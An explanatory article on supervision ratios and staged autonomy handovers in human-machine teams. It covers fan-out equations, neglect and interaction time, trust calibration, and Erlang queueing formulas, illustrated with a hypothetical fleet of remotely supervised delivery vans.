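# Supervision ratios and the staged handover of autonomy in human-machine teams

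## What a supervision ratio is and how it can govern a handover

A supervision ratio gives the number of people overseeing a group of machines, followed by the number of machines. At one to twenty, one person is responsible for twenty units, which may be drones, driverless cars, robots or software agents. The ratio widens when each person takes on more units and narrows when each person has fewer. Some machines need more than one person each, in which case the first number is larger than the second.

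Organisations can use the ratio to govern a staged handover of autonomy. As the machines prove competent and the people in charge come to trust them, each person oversees more units and has less authority over each step. Cost is part of the motive. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016), a series of laboratory studies with experienced military drone operators, lists savings on manpower and training among the reasons managers want fewer operators per aircraft.

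Managers of people call the same count the span of control, an older term for the number of subordinates who report directly to one superior. In 1933 V. A. Graicunas gave an arithmetical reason for keeping it small. A superior with n subordinates has n relationships with individual subordinates, n(n − 1) relationships among the subordinates to keep track of, and n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) relationships with groups of subordinates. The total is 100 for five subordinates and 222 for six. These are possible relationships, and a superior may need to attend to only a few of them. For example, someone supervising twelve machines that never interact has only twelve relationships to manage.

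The traditional limit of five or six subordinates also assumed a superior who actively watches everyone's work. In 1951, Ralph Davis thought three to eight subordinates right for senior managers and up to thirty for shop-floor supervisors, and nobody has since found an optimum that holds everywhere. For emergency response in the United States, *NIMS Management*, a training text from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), recommends one supervisor to five subordinates, within a range of three to seven, and lets the people at the incident judge when to depart from this. *Lesson 3*, also FEMA teaching material, lists factors that can change the figure, all of which matter for machines too: the type of incident, the task, the hazards and the distances involved.

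### Twelve vehicles in four stages

Any ratio much wider than one to one depends on supervisory control, in which a computer senses, acts and corrects itself while a person gives it instructions from time to time and receives information back. *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* (2026) uses the example of an operator with several robot arms. An operator who steers each arm directly has to work with them one at a time. Under supervisory control, the operator gives high-level instructions and steps in when ambiguity, risk or complexity requires it.

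An invented example shows how a handover might go. A company runs twelve small delivery vans, with nobody on board, in one business district.

At the start, each van has two people in a control room. One drives it remotely and the other watches the side and rear cameras. The ratio is two people to one van, with twenty-four people on shift. There is no supervisory control yet, because a person does all the steering and braking.

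The company then installs software that drives the vans. One person per van now watches it continuously and can take over immediately. This is called monitoring, which means watching a unit to notice faults that it does not report. Twelve people are on shift, and the supervision ratio is one to one.

In the third stage, three people each monitor four vans. Nobody can watch four vans at once, so each van goes unwatched for short periods. A van's neglect time is how long it can be left alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the supervisor spends understanding the van's situation and instructing it when it needs attention. A simple equation links these two times to fan-out, the number of machines one person can operate effectively at once.

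In the last stage one person supervises all twelve vans by answering requests and no longer watches them. A van that meets a blocked lane halts and sends a request; the supervisor looks at the scene, approves a way round and turns to other work. If a second van sends a request in the meantime, the delay before it gets attention is its wait time. A van that cannot continue enters a minimal risk condition, a safe state such as standing at the roadside. The company has lost its protection against silent failures, the errors that a machine makes without requesting help or raising an alarm. In the second stage, the person watching would have had a fair chance of stopping a van that mistook wet cement for road.

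The company can set a stage gate between stages. This is a decision point at which someone must show specified evidence before supervision drops. The gate might require a certain distance driven with no more than a set number of takeovers.

### What changes during a handover, and what may stand still

As the fleet went from two people per van to one person for every twelve vans, the decisions that a van could make alone also changed, but the vans never left the business district. A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions under which it is designed to work, and a fleet can go through a whole handover without enlarging it.

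The company might next send some vans across the river, where there are schools and street markets. It would be sensible to return to one supervisor per van there and keep one per twelve in the old district, so the fleet would have two ratios at once. Or the company might let the vans cross a solid line to pass a parked lorry without approval, while each supervisor still watched four vans. That would widen the vans' authority without changing the ratio.

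The ratio can also widen without a handover of autonomy. In their first study, Porat and colleagues asked five operators to monitor the engine readings and other health data of simulated drones. With a paper checklist and one aircraft's data on screen at a time, each operator handled five drones and could not imagine handling a sixth. Over several rounds of redesign, software flagged abnormal values and finally reduced each aircraft's data to one indicator on a map. Operators then managed fifteen to seventeen drones, although the drones had gained no new authority to act. The same five people took part in every round, at least a month apart, so practice may explain some of the gain, but it is unlikely to explain a threefold increase.

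Engineers have often tried to place such differences on a single scale of levels of autonomy. The best-known scale comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani, 2020) describes its ten levels. At the lowest level, the operator does everything. Midway, the computer suggests one action and carries it out if the operator approves. One level higher, it carries out the action unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time. At the highest level, the computer acts and ignores the operator. Road vehicles have a separate scale, from Level 0 to Level 5.

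The US Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by independent advisers to the Secretary of Defense, recommends that the Pentagon abandon levels of autonomy. The advisers had reviewed many department-funded studies of these levels and found the studies "not particularly helpful" to designers. They argued that levels focus attention on the computer, when results depend on how the computer and its operator share the work. They also argued that levels imply discrete steps where there is a continuum, and a single level for a whole mission. One aircraft can be at several levels at once, for example when it follows its route unaided while a person aims its camera.

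Their complaint bears on supervision ratios because a machine can move up the scale and need more people than before. The advisers wrote that programmes that treated the scale as a development plan added functions to the machine but neglected the interfaces that showed operators what it was doing. The resulting designs were brittle, and extra staff had to fill the gaps. The board proposed that designers instead decide, for each function, what the person does and what the computer does, and let that division vary with the phase of the mission and the level of command.

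The board relied on its members' reading of military programmes and had no controlled comparison. Atyabi and colleagues provide some independent support. They scored three hypothetical underwater vehicles, one autonomous, one semi-autonomous and one under full human control, on three other autonomy scales. All three vehicles scored the same on the Draper Laboratory scale, because it measures which functions a vehicle has, regardless of whether a machine or a remote person performs them. Scharre also abandons the single scale in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (2015). He separates the human's power to intervene, the complexity of the machine and the kind of decision it makes, and points out that a mine and a toaster score alike on the first two.

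Some laws still use levels. Germany's rules for driverless vehicles apply to Level 4 systems, and the label is useful there because it defines what a vehicle must be able to do without a driver. The board objected to using levels as a plan for building machines, and its argument on that narrower point is persuasive.

### Monitoring and answering requests

The standards body SAE defines remote assistance as information or advice that a distant person supplies when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to German law, which since 2021 has provided for a "technical supervisor" who need not watch continuously and acts when the vehicle asks for support. The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor proposes and refuse it if it would endanger someone. *Remote Assistance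 or Remote Driving* (2025) contrasts a remote assistant, who intervenes only in exceptional cases, with a remote monitor, who observes the vehicle's driving in real time.

Supervision ratios measure different burdens for monitoring and for answering requests. Monitoring takes attention even when nothing goes wrong, and each added unit leaves less for the others. One person monitoring twelve vans can give each van five minutes an hour. The work of answering requests depends on how often the vans ask and how long each answer takes. If every van asks once in two hours and an answer takes two minutes, all twelve occupy a fifth of the supervisor's time. A fleet may ask rarely because it drives well or because it fails to recognise its own mistakes, so the lighter workload does not show that the second arrangement is safer or that its vans are more capable. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation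 of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) explains that, under German law, the operator becomes involved only when the vehicle detects an event it cannot handle. A silent failure, which the vehicle does not detect, would therefore not involve the operator.

Real control rooms mix monitoring and responding. Shi and colleagues hold that an assistant who directs a vehicle beyond its operational design domain, for instance by telling it to drive on over an object it had stopped for, must monitor it until it is back inside. *HELP* (2026) describes a system for training robots in groups, with two people supervising twelve robots. One walks the floor, watches all the robots, resets them and flags those about to fail. The other takes over flagged robots through a virtual-reality headset. The ratio by headcount is one to six, although one person monitors all twelve robots and the other responds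 for all twelve.

Even among supervisors, the number of machines one person can handle depends on the task. In tests by Porat and colleagues, an operator could check the health of about fifteen drones but run the missions and cameras of at most three. When the researchers added graphs that helped trace the source of a fault, an operator could check the health of only ten, because tracing faults took up attention.

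Much of the difference between the jobs is in situation awareness, a person's current grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. Someone monitoring one van already has it, but someone answering requests must rebuild it each time, which adds to the interaction time. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey, cites work by Wong and Seet in which supervising more robots raised workload and could reduce situation awareness, so people who monitor can also lose it as units are added.

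As people watch less, more depends on trust. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They write that trust "supplants supervision when direct observation becomes impractical", which closely describes the fleet's last stage. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour, and a supervision ratio mostly fixes reliance. A supervisor with twelve unwatched vans relies on them even without trusting them. In practice, calibrated trust is therefore reliance that matches how reliable the machine is in the current conditions, and an organisation can get that match wrong for its supervisors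 when it sets the ratio. A later Defense Science Board study accordingly identified a need both to build trust in autonomous systems and to make them more trustworthy.

### The ratio as a result and the ratio as a rule

One use of a supervision ratio is to describe what the machines' competence makes possible. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robot-learning study, shows how such a figure arises. Its researchers measured how long a single robot ran and how much of that time a person spent intervening. For N robots that share one operator, the operator's average load is

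load = N × (intervention time ÷ running time).

The operator intervened for 21 of 2,472 seconds on a task with disks and for 42 of 1,365 seconds on a task with test tubes. At those rates, ten robots would occupy the operator for 8.5 per cent of the time on the disks and 30.8 per cent on the test tubes. Dividing running time by intervention time gives the number of robots at which the operator would never be idle, about 118 for the disks and 32 for the test tubes. No one could work at those limits, because robots would need help at the same time and some would have to wait, and the researchers never ran ten robots together. The estimate still shows that one operator's capacity varies almost fourfold with the task alone. Porat and colleagues wrote that the drone ratio had become "an outcome but not a target".

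A ratio can also be a rule that a commander or regulator sets as a limit. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and the operation of aircraft teams, cites the US civil rules for small drones. Without a waiver, one person may not fly, command or act as visual observer for more than one aircraft at a time, however capable the aircraft are. China sets a ratio for driverless taxis. FEMA's ratio of one to five is a weaker kind of rule, a norm that people on the spot may depart from.

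A staged handover needs both a workable ratio and a permitted one. Trials might show that one person could answer requests from twenty vans, while the regulator allows twelve. The stricter limit costs the company more in wages but leaves supervisors spare capacity for when a storm floods several streets and half the fleet needs help at once. The workable ratio might then drop to one person for five vans, so the permitted ratio has to be a maximum, and the company must have more people to call on.

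The company could keep to a ceiling of one to twelve and still move its supervisors from monitoring to answering requests, or send the vans across the river. A usable permit would also have to specify what the supervisor does, which decisions need approval, and where and in what conditions the vans may drive. For example, it could allow one person to supervise up to twelve vans by answering requests only, inside the business district, in daylight and dry weather, with no van crossing a solid line unless the supervisor approves. The regulator could then loosen or tighten each term separately as evidence came in.

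## How attention limits the number of machines one person can supervise

To estimate how many vans one person could handle, the company needs to know how long a van works after each instruction and how much of the supervisor's time the instruction takes. Two computer scientists at Brigham Young University, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), combined these quantities in an equation:

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

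Activity time runs from an instruction until the machine finishes, stops making progress or receives a new instruction. Suppose each instruction takes the operator one minute and gives a machine ten minutes of work. An operator who is never idle gives ten instructions in ten minutes, by which time the first machine needs another. On average, ten machines are working, and an eleventh would only add to the queue for instructions.

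Activity time differs from neglect time, because a machine can be working while its user watches it. A user who doubts a robot's distance measurements may watch it to make sure that it stops in the right place. That robot is active, but nobody is neglecting it. Olsen and Wood related the two times as follows:

activity time = overlap × interaction time + neglect time

Overlap is the share of the interaction time during which the machine is also working. A car has an overlap of one, because it moves while the driver steers it, and its neglect time is close to zero. Its activity time is therefore barely longer than its interaction time, and one person can drive only one car. A factory robot does no work while someone sets it up, so its overlap is zero, but after a day of set-up it may run for months. If it runs for sixty days, one person could keep sixty such robots running.

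Substituting the second equation into the first gives fan-out = overlap + neglect time ÷ interaction time. With an overlap of one, this becomes neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) had already proposed this form, and later researchers mostly use it. The choice of overlap changes the fan-out by at most one machine.

### Why each machine takes longer in a larger group

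Olsen and Wood divided interaction time into four parts. The operator reviews all the machines and selects the one that most needs attention (monitoring and selection), recalls that machine's goals and problems (context switching), works out what it should do (problem solving) and enters the instruction (command expression).

An operator takes longer to review twelve machines than two, and longer to switch between them when their situations are more varied. Interaction time should therefore rise with the number of machines, so a fan-out calculated from a trial with two vans is likely to be too high for twelve. More capable machines reduce this increase because they leave the operator fewer problems to solve. In Olsen and Wood's experience, entering the command took up little of the interaction time, so a faster keyboard or joystick would save little.

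Olsen and Wood could not time interactions directly, because most of an interaction takes place in the operator's head. Instead, they measured activity time and fan-out, then divided activity time by fan-out to get a value they called interaction effort. If their equation was right, interaction effort would depend on the interface and would stay the same when only the robots' ability changed. This tests whether the equation is consistent, which is a weaker check than comparing it with an independent measurement of interaction time.

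Fan-out was also hard to measure. One way is to add robots until the team's performance stops improving, a point Olsen and Wood called the fan-out plateau. Finding it requires separate runs with many different people for each team size, and realistic tasks can last from twenty minutes to several hours. Olsen and Wood instead gave each person far more robots than anyone could use and counted how many were active on average, although they accepted that the surplus robots might add to the person's load.

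### Races in a simulated maze

In Olsen and Wood's experiments, people guided robots through a simulated maze to find and touch targets as quickly as possible. They set each robot's goal by dragging a marker on a screen, which hid any area that no robot had visited. The researchers tried three types of robot. The simple robot headed straight for its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. The bouncing robot got past many obstacles but became trapped in dead ends. The planning robot could detect obstacles within a certain radius and work out the shortest way round them.

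Some of the students who first took the test alone made little effort, so the researchers organised races for eight people at a time, with cash prizes for the top three. Each person ran eight mazes, with 18 robots and 10 targets in each. The only change in the second competition was that it had fewer obstacles.

| Robot | Obstacle density | Fan-out | Activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
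| Simple | 35% | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bouncing | 35% | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Planning | 35% | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Bouncing | 22% | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| Planning | 22% | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

Fan-out more than tripled between the simple and planning robots, while interaction effort stayed near 3 with no statistically significant difference, which supports the equation. With fewer obstacles, fan-out rose by about a quarter for the simple robot and by 78 per cent for the planning robot. A company that measured its ratio on easy streets could therefore find that one person can supervise far fewer vans on difficult ones, even if the vans are very capable.

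The third competition repeated the first on a lower-resolution display, which forced people to scroll. Interaction effort rose by 46 per cent for the simple robot and by about 25 per cent for the other two. The planning robot's fan-out fell from 5.11 to 3.97, although the robot had not changed.

The equation did not hold when fan-out was very low. On the smaller display, the simple robot had a fan-out of only 1.12 and took significantly more interaction effort than the others, despite having the same interface. People were steering one robot almost continuously and did very little planning, so it was a different kind of work.

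Interaction effort also changed in a fourth competition, in which the researchers varied the robots' speed. A slower robot takes longer to reach an obstacle, so people can neglect it for longer. The bouncing robot's fan-out fell from 4.44 at the lowest speed to 1.62 at the highest, as the equation predicts, but its interaction effort also fell, from 3.51 to 2.53. Each robot thus took about 39 per cent more effort when four or five were active than when one or two were. Olsen and Wood attributed this to monitoring and context switching. The first competition showed no such increase, perhaps because the planning robots saved people as much effort on problem solving as the extra monitoring added.

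In some trials, the job was too small to keep every robot busy, a problem Olsen and Wood called task saturation. In their earliest trials, all the robots started in one corner, where most had little room to search. Even after the researchers spread the robots around the edge, fewer robots remained active as people found the targets. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, also identified task saturation as a limit when several operators supervise robots together. If a supervisor keeps only six vans busy, the company should first check whether there was work for a seventh.

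### Why neglect time depends on the person

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without a user. They placed a robot at a random point in a maze, gave it a random goal and timed how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. The measured times were consistently too high and did not fit the fan-out equation.

Videotapes of people using the simulated robots showed that they redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, although it could have run on for some time. They often did not trust the robots to work out low-level problems, so they set nearby goals that they thought the robots could reach. People would probably trust real robots even less, because the simulated ones never crashed. The researchers also had no good measure of how far a robot's activity overlapped with the user's attention. They therefore switched to activity time, which they could measure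 from the commands and the robots' movements.

A test of how long a machine can run alone gives only an upper limit on how long people will leave it alone. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, found that neglect time also changes with the size of the team. Twelve people used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to collect objects from a maze. To pick up each object, the person had to find a city on a map, which stood in for work such as examining a sensor image. After eight minutes the maze "blew up" and destroyed any robots still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

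The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots, then levelled off. Teams of six or eight collected only about three more objects than teams of two, although they reached objects deeper in the maze. They also lost more robots than teams of two or four. The best team size was between four and six, depending on the value of a robot relative to an object. Where losing a machine is expensive, as with a van in traffic, the best number of machines per person may be lower than the six at which collection levelled off.

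People supervising two robots micromanaged them and changed their routes when the robots seemed to behave erratically. People supervising eight tended to leave each robot alone until it reached its goal, which was also likely to be further away. Average neglect time therefore rose sharply with team size.

Interaction time was only about two seconds shorter with eight robots than with two. This seems to contradict Olsen and Wood's expectation, but Crandall and Cummings counted the time spent choosing a robot separately. Choosing did become harder, and they estimated that people with larger teams less often attended to the robot that most needed help.

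Crandall and Cummings then tested whether measurements from one team size could predict the best size. They tried four methods:

- Counting active robots gave higher answers when people had more robots. It gave a reasonable answer, about four, only from the eight-robot sessions.
- Neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 had the same fault, but its answers fell in the right range when people had six or eight robots.
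- Adding wait time to that equation gave steadier answers, which were too low.
- A method from Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, also used the robots' average performance with and without attention. It gave three robots from three of the team sizes and five from the other.

No method was consistently right. Crandall and Cummings also built a simulation that included how people chose between robots. Its predictions followed the general trend but became less accurate the further the team size was from the one they had measured. Data on people supervising two vans is therefore poor evidence of how well they would supervise twelve, and a company would do better to increase the number of vans per person in small steps and measure again after each.

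### Time spent waiting for the supervisor

A van may have to wait because the supervisor is helping another one, or because the supervisor has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, included both delays in the equation:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + wait time) + 1

Interaction time includes the time an operator spends thinking about a machine's problem. Wait time covers delays caused by queues and by losses of situation awareness.

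Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with twelve people, nine of them reserve officer trainees or serving military personnel. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. Each had one half-hour session with seven events that required replanning and another with thirteen. The researchers divided the people into groups of three and gave each group a different form of computer support:

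- a table of times and expected actions;
- a graphical timeline with the same information;
- a timeline that also warned of busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule;
- a timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within thirty seconds.

Unnoticed problems caused waits averaging 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues. Including waiting in the equation reduced the estimated capacity in the busier session by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on the form of support. Capacity fell by 36 per cent even for people whose software did the arming and firing. They still had to notice when a route or plan needed changing.

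Software that offers advice can take up the attention it was meant to save. The warnings of busy periods unexpectedly led people to become so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and long queues built up late in the busier session.

The experiment had only three people in each group, too few to rank the four designs with much confidence. Everyone supervised exactly four drones, so the capacities are calculated values that nobody checked by adding or removing aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell present their equation as an upper limit on capacity, but in Crandall and Cummings's maze it gave answers below the actual best team size.

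One likely reason is that the equation counts all waiting as time the operator loses. When a van waits in a queue, its supervisor is working on another van, and the equation already counts that work as interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell recorded waiting caused by unnoticed problems only when the operator was doing nothing else, so the operator really did lose that time. The equation is therefore more convincing for unnoticed problems than for queues.

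Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which performance worsened significantly once operators were busy for more than 70 per cent of the time. The original fan-out equation describes an operator who is always busy. If the equation gives a limit of ten machines, keeping the operator busy for less than 70 per cent of the time would reduce that limit to about seven, even before accounting for waiting time.

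### How long a machine can run and how long people think it can

The early redirections in Olsen and Wood's videotapes showed that neglect time depends on both what the robot can do and what the person does. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates how long the robot can operate by itself from how long the person estimates it can. The robot's actual ability sets the maximum fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that maximum as the gap between the estimate and the ability grows.

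In a study with human participants, Perkins and colleagues compared their model with the two most common earlier ones. Both earlier models overestimated the fan-out people achieved, and the new model was more accurate.

*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes a simulation designed for comparisons of this kind, based on an escape room. The player directs identical robots that carry keys to locks on a map. While instructing a robot, the player estimates how long it will work alone. The player then returns to a general view, which shows the robot's projected path and a countdown based on that estimate, but not its actual movement. The program can calculate the true time from the robot's distance and speed, so the researchers can directly measure the error in the player's estimate. They measure fan-out by recording the number of active robots every second.

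This design keeps observation of the robots from confounding the measurement, but it is very unlike a delivery round. The robots do very little, and the program has an exact figure for how long they can run, which no one has for a van in traffic. The researchers also count any activity as acceptable performance, so a robot carrying the wrong key would count as much as one carrying the right key.

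The same group has since tested the model further. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports that it again predicted fan-out better than two earlier models in a new simulation with more uncertainty. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found the same over three experiments. He describes the human part of the model as an attentional strategy, which is broader than an estimate of what the robot can do. This broader description makes sense because people may return to a robot early for reasons other than distrust. For example, those with only two robots in Crandall and Cummings's maze had little else to do. The evidence is promising, but the model needs to be tested by other researchers and with real machines.

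### A worked example

Suppose a delivery van can work unattended for nine minutes and each interaction with the supervisor takes one minute. If no van has to wait, one supervisor can handle 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10 vans. If each van waits half a minute for attention, the number falls to 9 ÷ (1 + 0.5) + 1 = 7.

Now suppose the supervisor trusts a van for only four of its nine minutes, then returns to it. The result is 4 ÷ (1 + 0.5) + 1 = 3.67, so the supervisor can handle three vans. Without the half-minute wait, the supervisor could handle five. This calculation puts the supervisor's four-minute estimate into Cummings and Mitchell's equation to illustrate the distinction that Perkins and colleagues draw, but it is not Perkins and colleagues' own model.

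Starting from the supervisor who can handle three vans, the company could make several improvements:

| Change | Calculation | Vans per supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 ÷ 1.5 + 1 | 3.67 |
| Van can run for 18 minutes, trust unchanged | 4 ÷ 1.5 + 1 | 3.67 |
| Interaction time falls to half a minute | 4 ÷ 1 + 1 | 5 |
| Waiting disappears | 4 ÷ 1 + 1 | 5 |
| Supervisor trusts the van for all 9 minutes | 9 ÷ 1.5 + 1 | 7 |
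| Van can run for 18 minutes and supervisor trusts it for all 18 | 18 ÷ 1.5 + 1 | 13 |

Doubling the van's competence doesn't help here until the supervisor relies on it. The company would gain more by finding out why the supervisor returns after four minutes. If the van sometimes fails in the fifth minute, the supervisor is right to return and the company's figure of nine is wrong. If the van is reliable, the company could show the supervisor its record or its planned route.

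A better interface can reduce both interaction time and waiting. An alert that identifies the van in trouble shortens the search and makes the supervisor less likely to miss a stop. A brief summary of what the van was doing helps with context switching, and a suggested way around an obstacle helps with problem solving. Porat and colleagues' redesigns of the drone display worked in a similar way.

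Trusting vans beyond their ability does not let one person supervise more of them. Suppose a supervisor leaves each of ten vans alone for fifteen minutes at a time, but each can work alone for only nine. Each van then works for ten minutes of every sixteen, including one minute of interaction with the supervisor, so on average only about six of the ten are working. The others may be standing still or, worse, driving badly.

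Vans that reliably ask for help avoid this loss, because the supervisor doesn't have to guess when to return. But needless requests also take up attention. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, criticise the usual measure of fan-out because it ignores false alarms.

### When the machines differ or affect one another

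These equations apply to identical machines with independent tasks. Crandall and Cummings state both assumptions openly, and real fleets often break them.

Differences between machines are the easier problem. Each machine takes up a share of the supervisor's attention equal to its interaction time divided by the sum of its neglect and interaction times. The shares can't add up to more than one. A van with nine minutes of neglect time and one minute of interaction time takes a tenth. A van driving among street markets might have the same interaction time but only two minutes of neglect time, and would take a third.

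A supervisor with six ordinary vans and one market van would therefore be busy 93 per cent of the time. Adding even two ordinary vans would bring the load to 113 per cent, although the seven vans' average neglect time of eight minutes gives a fan-out of nine, which suggests there is room for two more. A company with a mixed fleet should add up each van's share of the supervisor's time rather than average the neglect times.

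Dependence between tasks is harder to handle, because the time one machine needs can depend on all the others. If a van stops in a narrow street, three more may get stuck behind it, so that four requests arrive together. The supervisor then has to decide which van should reverse first, a problem that would not arise with a single van. Graicunas's count of relationships among subordinates applies to these vans. A fan-out measured with vans on separate streets would be too high for them.

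Dependence between machines' tasks can also help the supervisor. The robots in Crandall and Cummings's maze shared a map, so each robot's exploration helped the others. If one fallen tree blocks four vans, the supervisor may be able to give all four the same detour.

When a supervisor can instruct a whole group at once, interaction time depends less on the number of machines. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), a study of large swarms of simple simulated robots, reports that fan-out did not plateau in some tasks. Perkins concludes that people need to instruct robots in groups to supervise very large numbers of them, but that doing so makes them less able to observe and direct individual robots. For example, a supervisor could send twelve vans back to the depot with one command and fail to see that one van's exit was blocked.

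## Sharing supervisors across a fleet

So far each supervisor has had a separate group of machines. A company with several supervisors can instead let any of them help any machine. NASA researchers call this arrangement M:N. Shively (2022), in *Future Operations*, describes it as multiple operators supervising an increasing number of vehicles.

If the supervisors answer requests, the control room works much like a call centre, and queueing theory applies. The handling time is the interaction time for one request, and the supervisors' utilisation is the share of their time spent on requests. One can calculate how long a van waits from the request rate, the handling time and the number of supervisors.

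### The Erlang C formula

In the early twentieth century A. K. Erlang, a Danish mathematician, studied how often callers to a telephone exchange would find every line busy. The Erlang C formula covers callers who stay on the line until someone is free. It gives the probability P that a request has to wait:

P = X ÷ (S + X)

X = aᶜ ÷ (c! × (1 − ρ))

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!

The mean wait W, counting requests that get an immediate answer as zero, is then

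W = P ÷ (cμ − λ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- λ is the number of requests per minute from all the vans that share the queue.
- μ is the number of requests one supervisor can handle per minute, or 1 ÷ the mean handling time.
- a = λ ÷ μ is the workload, the average number of supervisors that the requests keep busy.
- c is the number of supervisors who share the queue, and c! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to c, so 3! = 6.
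- ρ = a ÷ c is the utilisation.
- X is the relative weight of all the situations in which every supervisor is busy, and S is the weight of those in which at least one is free.

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, at a steady average rate and independently of one another. It also assumes exponential handling times, with many short requests and a few long ones. If the mean is one minute, 37 per cent of requests take longer than a minute and 5 per cent take longer than three. The workload must also be smaller than the number of supervisors, or the queue grows without limit.

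### Shared and assigned supervisors

Suppose the delivery company now has 60 vans. Each needs help twice an hour, and a supervisor takes one minute on average to handle each request. That makes 120 requests an hour, so λ = 2 per minute, μ = 1 per minute and the workload a is 2. Three supervisors share the queue, so their utilisation is two-thirds.

For these figures X = 8 ÷ (6 × ⅓) = 4 and S = 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, so P = 4/9. The mean wait is 0.44 ÷ (3 − 2) = 0.44 minutes, or about 27 seconds.

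If the company instead assigns 20 vans to each supervisor, there are three separate queues, each with λ = ⅔ and c = 1. The probability of waiting rises to two-thirds and the mean wait to ⅔ ÷ (1 − ⅔) = 2 minutes. The supervision ratio is still one to twenty and the supervisors are equally busy, but waits are longer because one supervisor can have a queue while a colleague is idle. About 34 per cent of requests wait longer than two minutes in the separate queues, compared with 6 per cent in the shared one.

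Larger shared queues shorten the wait further. With 120 vans and six supervisors, the mean wait falls to about 9 seconds at the same ratio. A company could therefore measure a comfortable ratio in a big control room and then find it unworkable in a small town with one supervisor.

Waits also rise steeply as supervisors get busier. If requests for help from the 60 vans increase by 25 per cent, utilisation goes from 67 to 83 per cent and the mean wait triples to 84 seconds. At the original request rate, a fourth supervisor would cut the mean wait to 5 seconds.

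These figures hold only if a supervisor handles an unfamiliar van as quickly as a familiar one. A supervisor who always looks after the same 20 vans knows their streets and may remember what each was doing. If sharing adds 15 seconds to each request, the mean wait in the shared queue becomes 1 minute 45 seconds. Each request then puts a van out of action for three minutes, including waiting and handling, the same as with an assigned supervisor. How much sharing helps depends on how quickly the interface lets a supervisor understand an unfamiliar van.

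Whetten and colleagues found another reason not to treat supervisors as interchangeable. In their experiment, people working alone or in pairs directed simulated robots to search for bombs and mines. Both members of a pair could command any robot and had no assigned roles, but in many pairs one person concentrated on the mines and the other on the bombs. Pairs that divided the mine-sweeping robots more unequally tended to find more mines, with a correlation of 0.89. That figure is imprecise because there were few pairs, but it suggests that supervisors who share different kinds of machine may do well to specialise. A company could keep some of the benefits of both specialising and sharing by sending each request to the supervisor who knows the van and passing it to a colleague if that person is busy.

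Whetten and colleagues also simulated operators with spare time, who could return to a robot before its performance had fallen to the minimum. Team performance peaked when operators had half their capacity free. Two operators with five robots each outperformed one with ten, even after the researchers deducted 20 per cent for communication. The figure of half depends on the curves they assumed for how performance rises and falls, but the simulation does show that spare capacity can improve performance on an ordinary day.

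### Requests that cannot wait

A car joining a motorway at speed cannot wait half a minute for a remote supervisor, as a van stopped at a blocked lane can. In *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, Hickert, Li and Wu (2021) calculated how many remote supervisors a fleet would need if a person took control of every potentially dangerous merge. In their model, a self-driving car requests a supervisor when it and a vehicle already on the motorway could both reach the merging point within a few seconds at full acceleration. They set this limit at 5 to 8 seconds because people in an earlier study had needed that long to take over a vehicle safely.

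For such requests, what matters is the proportion that find every supervisor busy. A related formula, Erlang B, gives it:

proportion missed = (aᶜ/c!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ/c!)

If the delivery company's requests could not wait, three supervisors would miss 21 per cent of them. For the same workload, the company would need eight supervisors, or about one for every seven vans, to miss fewer than one request in a thousand.

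Hickert and colleagues compared three kinds of self-driving car, in traffic that also contained human drivers:

- Unconnected cars exchange no information. A merging car has to allow for any of them accelerating as hard as possible.
- Connected cars transmit their planned paths, so a merging car needs to allow only for where they will be.
- Cooperative cars also slow down or speed up to leave a gap. One that slows down holds back the human drivers behind it as well.

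When 30 per cent of vehicles were self-driving and the cars did not cooperate, a team of supervisors covered just over 90 per cent of the merges that needed a supervisor. When the cars cooperated, the same team covered 99.9999 per cent, missing one in a million.

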